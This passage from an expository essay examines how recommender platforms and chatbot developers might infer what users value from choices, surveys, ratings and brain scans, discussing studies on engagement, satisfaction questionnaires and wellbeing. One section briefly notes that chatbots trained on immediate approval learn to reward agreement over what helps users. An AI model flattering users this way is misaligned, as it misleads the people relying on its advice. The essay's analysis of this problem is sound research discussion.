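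Surveys can help show why sessions run long. Suppose users report after each session how much they got out of it, perhaps with some error, and the platform plots the reports against session length. If q is greater than p, average utility eventually rises with length, because long sessions mostly reflect lasting interest. If p is greater, long sessions mostly reflect an inability to leave, and average utility eventually falls. (When the two are equal, it rises only if v̄ is more than twice W.) For example, with v̄ = 3, W = 1, q = 0.6 and p = 0.75, average utility is 2.0 for sessions of one item, 2.7 for five, 1.4 for ten and −5.7 for twenty. A platform that found this rise and fall in its survey data could conclude that its content was valuable but too hard to stop consuming.

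Such a survey can be small, because it only has to show the shape of the curve. The platform can use it as a check and keep using behavioural data for everything else. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay, since any time they stayed beyond that is a measure of p. They warn against minimising this kind of regret, because it is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

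### The assumption behind every signal

The survey theorem assumes that the reflective self fills in the survey. If users who have just watched for two hours rate the session lower because they think they should, ratings will fall with session length even if those users enjoyed every minute. A non-choice signal narrows down the rival explanations only if we assume a particular link between the signal and what the person values, and that assumption needs defending too.

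Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, are unusually open about theirs. Their recommender assumes that each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and a temptation value v, which is its immediate appeal. Choices and ratings both mix the two, in different proportions:

choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v

rating score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F) v

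The crucial assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C for every user, so that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the developer knows both scores exactly, and that an item has a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 4. If λ_C is 0.4 and λ_F is 0.8, solving the equations gives an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 8, so the item is junk. If the two weights are swapped, the same scores give an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 2. If the weights are equal, the rating adds no information. Anwar and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that people usually reflect more when rating than when choosing. This is plausible when someone rates a film they finished the night before, but less plausible when they give a thumbs-up while scrolling through a feed.

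The report of guilt that separated Norma from the second woman has the same weakness. The second woman might report guilt only because decent people are supposed to feel it, and a well-meaning third party would then give her everything and make her worse off. In an experiment on dividing money, Bernheim and colleagues used people's choices to determine how heavily guilt counts against pride, happiness and other reported feelings. This method still requires that the questions cover the feelings that matter, which they test, and that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind, which they assume.

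Looking inside the person doesn't remove the need for an assumption either. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She holds a hand that only one pair of cards could beat, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If she were a computer program, the code could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. The parts of a brain have no labels, so a researcher who decodes a brain recording has to assume what they represent.

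Even economists who infer welfare from choices alone have to assume that the menu of options doesn't itself affect welfare, and choices can't confirm this. Kőszegi and Rabin make the point by comparing psychologists who watch people smile, neuroscientists who study brain scans and theorists who consult their own intuitions, all of whom go beyond observed choices. Which assumption is safest depends on the case, and sometimes it is the economist's. As Kőszegi and Rabin point out, no one's choices could refute the idea that they would be happiest with a painful early death as their only option, but common sense rules it out. It's reasonable to ignore the menu when someone is comparing two kettles, but not when a feed's designers can search an enormous stock of clips for the ones people can't stop watching.

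### Can commitment devices fill the gap?

A defender of using choices alone can reply that people reveal these things by what they do about their own temptations. The developer can offer a lock at ten and see who accepts. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several similar clues. Users may leave as soon as a suggested break appears, more of them may add breaks to their feeds as the platform optimises for engagement, or sessions may lengthen while fewer people open the app. A developer can easily collect these clues from everyone, and they are better evidence than session length. But to interpret them, the developer must already have a view of how a break affects people, which the clicks don't provide.

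Someone who refuses the lock is particularly hard to interpret. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who would be happier without the temptation but never removes it, because doing so would mean admitting weakness. Such a viewer turns down the lock and watches until midnight, but so does one who simply likes the videos, and one who wrongly expects to stop at ten without help. If the app imposed the lock, it would annoy the viewer who likes the videos and suit the other two.

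Someone who accepts isn't much easier to interpret. Suppose that guilt fades as a decision gets further from its result, so that handing the decision to somebody else costs Norma 2 instead of 5. She now compares 8 with 6 and hands it over, which suggests that she would rather be given all the money than the split. But another woman might value all the money at 5 and the split at 6, feel no guilt, and get 3 from the pleasure of leaving decisions to others. She also compares 8 with 6 and hands it over, even though she would rather be given the split. To rule out this second explanation, an economist has to assume that people have no feelings about the choice between menus. Bernheim and colleagues show that choices up to that level can't test this assumption, and that using higher-level choices to test it requires the same assumption about those choices.

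They also have survey evidence that the feelings persist. They asked about 500 people to imagine a charity collector at the door. In one version the respondent knows who it is and decides not to answer, and in the other the respondent is out and sees the visit on a doorbell camera. The collector gets nothing either way, but people inclined to give reported more guilt when they had decided not to answer, by more than 30% of the scale. Someone who trusts only choices would disregard these answers because they are only words. Gul and Pesendorfer could add that Norma is better off with the split by definition, because she chooses it. But that definition treats both women the same, so it leaves out the one difference that matters to anyone who has to decide for them.

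The reply is strongest when each user decides and lives with that decision, as with an optional lock, and weakest when a company takes what some people chose for themselves as a reason to impose it on everyone. In another of the surveys, Bernheim and colleagues asked about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings from 10% to 30%, as an aid to self-control. Of the respondents, 44.0% said the higher penalty would make them better off if they could choose it themselves, but only 19.3% said it would if the government imposed it.

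## Using other signals to predict what people would choose

A developer who treats choices as the standard can still use survey answers or brain recordings, but only to forecast choices. This suits a company that wants to know what users would do with a feature it has never offered, such as a nightly time limit. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, call the general procedure non-choice revealed preference. Researchers first record people's reactions, such as ratings or brain responses, to many options without asking them to choose. Next they let people make real choices among some of the options and fit a model that links the reactions to the choices. They then use the model to predict choices among the remaining options from people's reactions to them.

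The model can learn from people's choices how much to discount any exaggeration, and it gives almost no weight to a signal with no predictive value. Smith and colleagues doubt that even a traditional economist would object in principle, because the goal is still to predict choices. Experiments are needed to test how accurate the predictions are.

### Correcting what people say they would do

In *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, Bernheim and colleagues apply this correction to what people say they would buy. Let H be the share of people who say they would buy a snack at a given price, and Y the share who really buy it. In the simplest version, the researcher fits

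Y = βH

to the cases with real purchases, and then estimates the effect of a price change as

β × (H at the new price − H at the old price)

Suppose that half as many people buy as say they would, so β is 0.5. If 60% say they would buy pretzels at 25 cents and 40% say they would at 75 cents, their answers suggest that the higher price would lose 20 buyers for every 100 people asked. The corrected estimate is 10. The full version uses several questions about each snack, including some about motives such as temptation or how the purchase would look to others, and gives each question its own weight.

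Some participants had made real decisions at both 25 and 75 cents, so Bernheim and colleagues knew the true effect of price and could test the model by hiding part of the data. In one test, the model was given purchases of each snack at only one price, and that price was correlated with demand. Comparing cheap snacks with expensive ones would then confuse the effect of price with the snacks' popularity, but the corrected answers gave an estimate close to the truth. The model also did well when it was given purchases only at 75 cents and had to predict the effect of charging 25. It did less well when it had to predict the effect of charging 75 cents from purchases at 25, because the answers about snacks at 75 cents fell partly outside the range it was trained on. A forecast for a nightly lock could fail in the same way if users feel more strongly about the lock than about any feature the app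 already has.

The researchers also tried to get better answers in the first place, for instance by asking people to take the questions seriously or to say what others would choose. This usually added new errors without removing the old ones.

They then tested the method on a website where members of the public lend money to small borrowers. Some borrowers' profiles carry a matching offer, in which a sponsor adds to what the public lends. Online workers assessed profiles with and without a match, and the researchers related these assessments to how quickly the real profiles had attracted money. The website then assigned matches at random, and the method's estimate was again close to the true effect found this way. The method also suggested that a match has twice the effect on profiles that don't currently get one as on those that do, which the experiment couldn't show. The difference may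 arise because profiles that attract sponsors also attract lenders without a match.

Bernheim and colleagues don't recommend the method everywhere, because it depends on a stable relation between people's answers and their choices. They expect it to work best when researchers can describe the option fully and respondents can picture the decision. Someone who hears at noon about a lock at eleven can easily picture the lock, but perhaps not how much they will want one more clip at five to eleven.

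### Ratings and bids

Economists usually trust an answer more when money depends on it. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, tested whether this trust is justified. One group rated 144 snacks from 0 to 4, and nothing depended on their ratings. A second group stated the most they would pay for each snack, from $0 to $4. Under the rules, a computer draws a random price, and a person whose bid is at least that high gets the snack at that price. This rewards honesty, because bidding too low risks missing a snack that is worth the price, and bidding too high risks overpaying. A third group rated the snacks knowing that they might receive the higher-rated of two random snacks.

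Everyone then made 300 choices between pairs of snacks, and one of those choices could determine what they got to eat. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the person picked the snack they had valued more highly.

| How people valued the snacks | Choices forecast correctly in the laboratory | Choices forecast correctly online |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratings | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Ratings that could decide the snack | 76.1% | 73.2% |
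| Bids with real money | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The online version used 80 snacks and 200 choices, and its differences were so small that they showed up in only some of the statistical tests. But real stakes did not improve the forecasts in either version. A bid is a choice with consequences and a plain rating is a stated evaluation, so here the non-choice signal predicted later choices better than the choice data did.

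The likely reason for this result is that people bunched their bids. If someone would pay about a dollar for nearly any snack, their bids reveal little about which ones they prefer, whereas a rating scale encourages people to spread their answers out. When Hascher and colleagues dropped all pairs with ratings within half a point or bids within 50 cents of each other, the laboratory gap shrank from 6.6 points to 2.5. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because people spent longer on the bids than on the ratings.

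These were small choices that people made soon after rating the same snacks, and they had little reason to give ratings that made them look good. Unlike a bid, a rating also can't show how many people would pay a dollar for something. Asking people how much they like each clip may still be enough for a recommender that has to rank clips. But a company that needs to know how many users would accept a lock has to correct their answers using data on what they do.

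### Snacks in a scanner

Brain recordings are far more expensive than ratings, so they have to offer something ratings don't. Smith and colleagues chose them for a first test because a scan of the whole brain captures a broad range of reactions. They paid each participant $100 to lie in a scanner and look at pictures of 100 snacks, three times per snack. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. The participants had not eaten for four hours. They knew that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods, but not that they would later choose between the foods.

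After the scan, they made 50 choices between pairs, with each snack appearing in only one pair. The decoder worked with the difference D between the brain's responses to the two snacks:

P(first snack chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ₀ + γ·D)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added constant γ₀ and each snack's score computed from the brain's response to it. The weights γ determine how much each voxel counts. With about 45,000 voxels and only 50 choices, a decoder can fit the data perfectly by chance. Smith and colleagues therefore used a fitting method that sets most weights to zero. They fitted the decoder to 48 choices, forecast the other two, and repeated this until they had a forecast for all 50.

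An earlier version of the experiment was flawed because the same snacks kept coming up in the 200 pairs that the first ten participants chose from. The decoder predicted well over 80% of their choices, which the researchers thought was too good to be true. Among so many voxels, some will respond to a single snack by chance. The decoder could use such a voxel to recognise the snack and then rely on how often that snack had been chosen in other pairs, without measuring how much the person liked it.

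With the corrected design, the decoder correctly predicted 61.3% of choices across 17 people, against 50% for guessing. Individual results ranged from 44% to 76%. The predictions were significantly better than guessing for nine people, with an average accuracy of 68.2%, and close to useless for the other eight. The 68.2% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works because it includes only the people for whom it worked, though chance alone would produce only about one such person in 17. For those nine, the predicted probabilities were also roughly accurate. When the predicted probability of a choice rose by 10 percentage points, its actual frequency rose by about 8.

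Smith and colleagues also collected liking ratings from the same people at the end, but they didn't test whether the brain data added anything to subjective reports, which is the first thing a developer would ask. They presented the work as a proof of concept and left that question for later.

*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) provides some evidence on whether other signals can predict what people would choose. The researchers scanned the brains of 30 people as they decided whether to put money towards 36 documentary projects from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it had made them feel. The researchers then forecast each person's own decisions and which projects would reach their funding goal on the website weeks later.

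| Data used | Individual decisions forecast correctly | Website outcomes forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (plus the sample's own decisions, for website outcomes) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% |

Adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve predictions of individual decisions. The comparison favours the ratings somewhat, because people gave them after deciding and may have rated the projects they had just funded more highly. But the gap between the ratings and the brain data is almost 30 points. This result matters for recommenders, which usually need to predict what a particular user will choose. The ratings and decisions, however, predicted the website outcomes no better than chance, while the brain data did slightly better than chance, both in this sample and in a second one.

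### Forecasting a crowd

Why would a few dozen brains forecast a market better than the same people's decisions? Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, suggest an answer. They split the value of an option into a part that most people share and a part that is peculiar to each person:

U = V(shared) + V(individual)

A person's decision depends partly on responses they share with other people and partly on responses particular to them. If the first emotional reaction to an option mostly reflects the shared part, measuring that reaction should help forecast what other people will do, even people unlike those whose brains were scanned. Researchers looked for this reaction in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain linked to the pleasant anticipation of rewards.

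The researchers reused scans from two earlier studies, one of 32 people deciding whether to fund Kickstarter projects and one of 33 people watching YouTube videos they could skip (both counts are after exclusions). They then recruited 2,956 people online to say which projects they preferred, and 992 to say whether they would keep watching each video. They sorted each online group into quarters by how closely its members resembled the scanned volunteers in age, education, income and other characteristics.

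Laboratory decisions forecast the online answers about Kickstarter projects only among the quarter of online respondents who most resembled the volunteers. For the videos, they did not forecast the answers even in that group. In both experiments, activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the answers of both the most and the least similar quarters. In the most similar Kickstarter quarter, laboratory decisions alone explained 19% of the variation between projects, and adding brain activity raised this to 36%.

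Unlike in the snack experiment, the volunteers were making decisions in the scanner, so these recordings don't show how people react when they have nothing to choose. The online answers were also weaker evidence than purchases because they were stated evaluations. The next video came up whatever people said about the last one. The forecasts cover only 36 projects and 32 videos.

A company might still use such a signal to decide which new clips to try first when it has no viewing data. The researchers estimate that 20 to 25 volunteers would be enough for markets like these. But the signal works on crowds because it leaves out much of what is particular to each person, which is largely what a recommender is meant to identify. Scanning two dozen students won't reveal which users like choral music. Activity in another region, which the researchers associate with weighing up an option more fully,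 didn't forecast the online answers. Initial attraction to an option generalized best from one group to another, and it may also be what keeps people watching short videos late into the night.

### A perfect forecast of a bad night

Suppose a decoder could predict every swipe a viewer will make tonight. An app that used those predictions would line up two hours of clips that the viewer would have chosen, and the next morning the viewer would say the time was badly spent. Better predictions might even lengthen the session by removing the occasional dull clip that gives the viewer a chance to go to bed.

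Adding the morning complaint to the model doesn't solve this. The model gives the complaint whatever weight best predicts the evening's viewing. If people who complain go on to watch as much as people who don't, that weight is zero. If the heaviest viewers complain the most, the model will predict more viewing from people who complain and recommend more clips to them.

The viewer's morning complaint might better predict whether they would accept a lock offered at seven in the evening. But a more accurate prediction doesn't show whether accepting the lock should override the swipes at eleven. Gul and Pesendorfer would see no mistake to correct, but anyone who thinks the morning complaint might be right needs more than a prediction to decide which choice should count.

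### Weighing feelings by choices

In the money-division experiment in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim and colleagues combine people's choices with their reported feelings to value outcomes that people did not choose themselves. They ask people how each option makes them feel, estimate from real choices how much weight people give to each feeling, and apply those weights to the feelings people report when somebody else decides.

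The 2,365 people in the main part of the experiment played seven rounds of a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. In the first round they could take $2 and give their partner 50 cents, or take $4 and give nothing. Sharing became more attractive in later rounds, and the proportion who chose the more equal division rose from 32% to 83%. For both options in each round, people rated seven feelings on a five-point scale: guilt, pride, satisfaction with the money, a sense of fairness, a sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction.

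Moving overall satisfaction from the bottom of the scale to the top raised the chance of choosing an option by 39 percentage points. Happiness added 31 points and satisfaction with the money added 28, while guilt subtracted 13 and unfairness 10. The other feelings still mattered after the model included happiness and overall satisfaction, which suggests that those two don't capture everything people cared about. Noisy answers could produce the same pattern, but correcting for noise with each person's answers from the previous round hardly changed the results. Compared with people's choices, answers about happiness and overall satisfaction seem to give too much weight to pleasant feelings such as pride, and too little to guilt and unfairness. A measure based on either one alone substantially undervalued the more equal divisions.

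The same people also reported their feelings about divisions assigned by a computer. To express the results in dollars, the researchers calculated how much the weighted total of feelings rose for each extra dollar the computer gave someone whose partner got nothing. If a dollar raises the total by 0.4 and the guilt of choosing lowers it by 0.4, the guilt is equivalent to losing a dollar.

On average, people valued a less equal division $1.03 more when the computer assigned it than when they chose it themselves, and a more equal division $0.37 more. Taking $4 by choice was worth only $2.68 to them on average when the partner could have had 50 cents, and $2.31 when the partner could have had $2. As a result, people preferred the more equal division to the less equal one by $0.80 more when they made the choice themselves. Someone who divided the money for people by copying the choices they had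 made would overstate how much they wanted to share, and overstate the proportion who were better off with the equal division by between 7% and more than 15%.

The gain depended partly on whether people could see which division the computer had passed over. When they could, it fell to $0.17 for the more equal divisions, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, but remained $0.76 for the less equal ones. Recommenders are closer to the version where the alternative was hidden, because users rarely see the options the system rejected.

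In another part of the experiment, people could take a payment to leave the game without their partner finding out. An economist might use the payments they accepted to estimate what the game was worth to them. In two of the three games tested, this estimate was about $0.90 lower than the one based on reported feelings. Having the option to leave made the game less pleasant, and leaving also felt bad. A platform that measured a feature's value by how many people switch it off could make a similar error.

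The method tolerates some misreporting. If everyone doubles the guilt they report, the fitted weight on guilt halves and the valuations stay the same. It fails if people answer differently about outcomes that someone else controls, for example because they hope to influence the decision. The researchers could check that the weights were stable across kinds of choice, and weights fitted to the games with a way out predicted choices in the ordinary games well. They couldn't check the computer-assigned outcomes this way because nobody chose them, and adding choices between menus wouldn't solve the problem. Smith and colleagues had responded to a similar complaint about unverifiable forecasts. They pointed out that all extrapolation has this problem, and that success across a wide range of testable cases justifies some confidence in the rest. That is a fair defence of predicting what someone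 would choose, but it doesn't justify the hybrid's assumption that people care only about their own states of mind.

For the viewer, the developer could ask how amused, restless and tired another clip would leave them, use the times when they stop watching to estimate how much weight they give each feeling, and then use those weights to value an evening on which the app stops by itself. If the viewer wrongly expects to feel fine the next day, the developer could correct the mistake by asking again in the morning and using the later answer. But if the viewer knows they will be tired and swipes anyway, the method will give tiredness a small weight and treat the tired morning as only slightly bad. The weight might be larger if it were estimated from choices made at noon.

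## The case for training on reported satisfaction and wellbeing

Some researchers would go further than weighting feelings by choices and would make people's reports part of what the system maximises. If viewers keep saying that they wasted their evenings, a recommender trained this way should change what it shows them, even if the complaints don't predict any of their choices.

The main attraction of this position is that users still make the judgement. A night nurse who enjoys two hours of silly videos can tell the app so and keep getting them, whatever its engineers think. Developers can't stay neutral anyway. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that designers have to specify something for a recommender to maximise, so they need some idea of good results to avoid bad ones. A company that declines to ask about satisfaction will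 probably keep maximising clicks and time spent.

But reports of satisfaction are harder to act on than requests. An app can follow an instruction to show nothing after eleven, but when someone says that last night was a waste of time, the developer has to work out what would have been better. Stray and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta, Google and Spotify, listed learning from feedback other than behaviour among the field's open problems.

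### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Platforms that survey a few users predict everyone else's answers from what the logs contain, such as the topic of the clip and how long the person watched, and add the prediction to the ranking score. In a simple version,

score = expected minutes watched + w × P(satisfied)

The weight w is the number of minutes of viewing that one satisfied answer is worth to the company. Suppose a gossip clip would hold a user for 2 minutes with a 40% chance of a satisfied answer, and a cooking clip would hold the same user for 1.5 minutes with a 70% chance. The gossip clip scores higher if w is 1 (2.4 to 2.2), but the cooking clip scores higher if w is 2 (2.9 to 2.8).

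YouTube's researchers described a system of this kind in 2019, and Meta uses similar ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook predicts whether a user would call a post worth their time or inspirational, and Instagram predicts whether they would call a video entertaining or funny. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms found that the same model's predictions were not equally good for content about cats and content about politics.

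In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail such a system, which they built at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. On about 0.5% of views, the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen, and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. Fewer than 2% of the people who see the question respond, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000.

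If the developers simply mixed these answers in with the behavioural data, they would hardly affect the result. Li and colleagues therefore keep the main ranking model, which learns from behaviour, and attach a small extra network that learns only from the answers. When one clip got a better answer than another, the extra network learns to score it higher, using the same formula that chatbot developers use for comparisons. Each part can use the other's output, but the few answers can't disturb what the main model has learned from behaviour, and the flood of behavioural data can't overwrite the extra network. A third term in training then pushes the main model's ranking towards the order that the answers suggest:

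total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × answer loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The two λs determine how much weight the system puts on fitting the answers and how strongly the answers influence the final ranking. The company tested the system against its existing recommender for seven days, in two settings, on 5.1% of its traffic.

| Change compared with the existing recommender | First setting | Second setting |
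|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The changes are small, but Kuaishou had already tuned its existing recommender extensively. Watch time rose along with satisfaction, which suits the company, so the test gives no evidence about what Kuaishou would do if users who were more satisfied watched less.

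The satisfaction question also reveals little about whether viewers later regret the evening. It appears once someone has watched seven seconds or half of a clip, and Li and colleagues designed it to capture the immediate experience of that clip. A person could truthfully tap "satisfied" on every clip and still regret watching for so long. To validate the question, Li and colleagues showed that people who tapped "dissatisfied" also engaged with the clip less than they usually did, which is evidence that they weren't tapping at random. But a company asks the question because it suspects that behaviour is sometimes misleading, and average agreement between answers and behaviour doesn't show which to believe when they conflict.

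### Who answers

People who answer a survey often differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 1,000 viewers see the question and half of them are satisfied. Satisfied viewers answer 10% of the time and the others 5%, perhaps because people who dislike a clip swipe it away sooner. The platform receives 50 satisfied answers and 25 dissatisfied ones, so it would estimate from the survey that 67% of viewers are satisfied.

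Statisticians correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each group's answers by the rate at which that group responds:

50 / 0.10 = 500 satisfied viewers

25 / 0.05 = 500 dissatisfied viewers

This restores the true figure of 50%, but only if the platform knows both response rates, which depend on the satisfaction it is trying to measure. Its records show only that 75 people out of 1,000 answered, and what they said. It would have received the same answers if 667 viewers had been satisfied and both groups had responded at a rate of 7.5%. This is a problem of identification, so even asking a million viewers wouldn't distinguish the two possibilities.

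A platform can estimate response rates from things it records about everyone, such as age, time of day and how much of the clip they watched. Weighting by these estimates works if people with similar records are equally likely to answer whether or not they are satisfied. The platform could test this by paying a random sample of the people who ignored the question to answer it. Li and colleagues mention inverse propensity weighting as an earlier remedy, and criticize many existing methods for depending on strong causal assumptions. Their own rule for showing the question excludes some viewers entirely, and weighting can't correct for that. Someone who abandons a long clip after two seconds never sees the question, and such viewers are probably some of the least satisfied.

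Non-response harms a ranking less if it affects every clip in the same way. At the rates above, a clip that satisfies 60% of viewers would show 75% in the survey and still rank above the clip that satisfies half and shows 67%. But if the better clip's viewers answered at the same rate whether they liked it or not, it would show its true 60% and rank below the worse clip. A singer whose devoted fans are eager to report satisfaction could gain this advantage over a plumber whose viewers use the videos and then forget them.

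### What Twitter users said they wanted

At Kuaishou, the answers adjusted a feed that still depended mostly on behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined how a feed might look if people's own judgements decided the order. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

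The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary among the most recent tweets. Researchers often treat 0.2 as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one.

| What readers reported | Ranked tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
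| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| The reader's opinion of their political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with this ranking than with a chronological feed. But people preferred the chronological feed's political tweets when researchers asked them what they wanted, which supports the case for asking. However, the ranking made people a little happier as well as angrier, and across all tweets they slightly preferred its selection, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike.

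Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they gave each of roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them more of what they already agree with.

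Defenders of stated preferences can't easily dismiss this as an impulse, because participants had read each tweet and answered a series of questions about it. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding from Facebook, where engagement ranking favoured people of the user's own race or religion and using stated preferences reduced the effect. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect won't remove it, and a designer who objects to it must appeal to something other than the user's own judgement, such as other people's interests.

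Many tweets had the same score, and the simulation broke these ties at random. When the researchers instead ranked tweets hostile to either side below others with the same score, hostility fell sharply and the feed contained no more tweets from people's own side than before. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from political opponents if the pool contained more of them. Nobody scrolled through the simulated feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with it or would have closed the app.

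### How much the answers should count

A developer who has both clicks and stated preferences still has to choose a weight for each. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, faced this choice when they built a live news service for researchers. Their subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale, and the system also learns from the articles they click. The team found no research on news recommenders that used such declared interests, and few standard accuracy measures account for whether recommendations match them. They still judge the mixture largely by looking at the recommendations, a method they find unsatisfactory.

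Large platforms can also choose by keeping whatever brings users back. Several said at the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. Similarly, when YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown by three months.

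If a company uses retention to decide whether a survey term stays in its ranking formula, it is using satisfaction to predict whether users will choose to return, even though the ranking algorithm optimizes for satisfaction. If reported satisfaction matters in itself, a company should sometimes keep a term that makes users more satisfied but leads them to visit less often. None of the platforms' published results describes a company doing this, and companies have an obvious reason not to.

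The company also chooses the question. Workshop participants had found large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted the "good for the world" question because answers to it correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey isn't an independent reason to show users less misinformation, though they may well benefit from the change.

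Questions about people's lives as a whole are harder to use. Significant ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16 divided by the square of the effect size in each group, so it would need 6,400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. A large platform can manage that, but an effect of 0.01 would require 160,000 per group, and the platform makes many changes a year. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had a major ranking change and users who had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such results don't prove that platforms have no effect, partly because ranking also changes what people post, which experiments on individual users miss.

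Workshop participants suggested asking users about their last session, as a middle course between asking about one clip and asking about life in general. Some platforms already do this when users next open the app. The answers are close to the viewer's judgment the next morning, and they cover the period the viewer regrets. But the survey misses anyone whose last session was so bad that they never came back.

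### A chatbot mode for long-term wellbeing

A chatbot's reply can affect what someone does for weeks, for example by encouraging them to leave a job. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on immediate approval suits tasks such as coding and summarising, where the user can judge the result at once. It suits personal advice much less, because what people want to hear often differs from what would help them, and training on approval rewards agreement. They propose that every chatbot provider offer at least one widely accessible opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. By long-term wellbeing they mean how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time, not their mood during the conversation.

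In this mode, the user would choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. With the user's consent, the provider would ask them days or weeks later about things like regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Anderson and colleagues want providers to use these answers to evaluate the mode first, and to train on them only where they have validated them. Providers would also have to publish what each mode optimises for and repeat the same tests after every major update.

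The obvious objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues reply that the user picks the mode and can leave it at any time, and that the assistant must briefly justify any disagreement by referring to evidence or the user's stated goals. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to examine those too. Their reply is a good answer to the complaint that a company is overruling its users. But, as with a lock on the app, someone who chose the coach earlier can switch to the concierge when they most want praise for their plan.

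The user may also choose the mode without choosing the measure used to train it. An assistant trained to reduce regret might discourage someone from starting a risky business, while one trained on progress towards goals might encourage it. Tying the assistant's advice to the user's own goals reduces this problem, but the developer still has to decide which follow-up answers to reward when a person has made progress and regrets it.

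Another objection concerns privacy. Follow-up questions ask about people's lives, and Anderson and colleagues also want the mode to watch for warning signs such as rising distress, lost sleep and repeated requests for reassurance. They accept that measurement is difficult and should be minimal and optional, but argue that companies already optimise for proxies such as engagement, which can shape people's lives without anyone auditing the results. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but detecting lost sleep would require a company to infer more about its users than counting thumbs-up does.

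In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, make a related case and draw a warning from recommender systems. When platforms decided to pursue long-term value, they mostly measured it by retention and continued engagement. A chatbot company whose users ignore its follow-up questions could easily do the same and count return visits as a sign that people are flourishing. Denton and colleagues don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of the good life, since standards of wellbeing differ between cultures. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual erosion of expertise. A doctor could be satisfied with every reply and report a pleasant year while losing expertise.

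### Crediting one reply for an outcome weeks later

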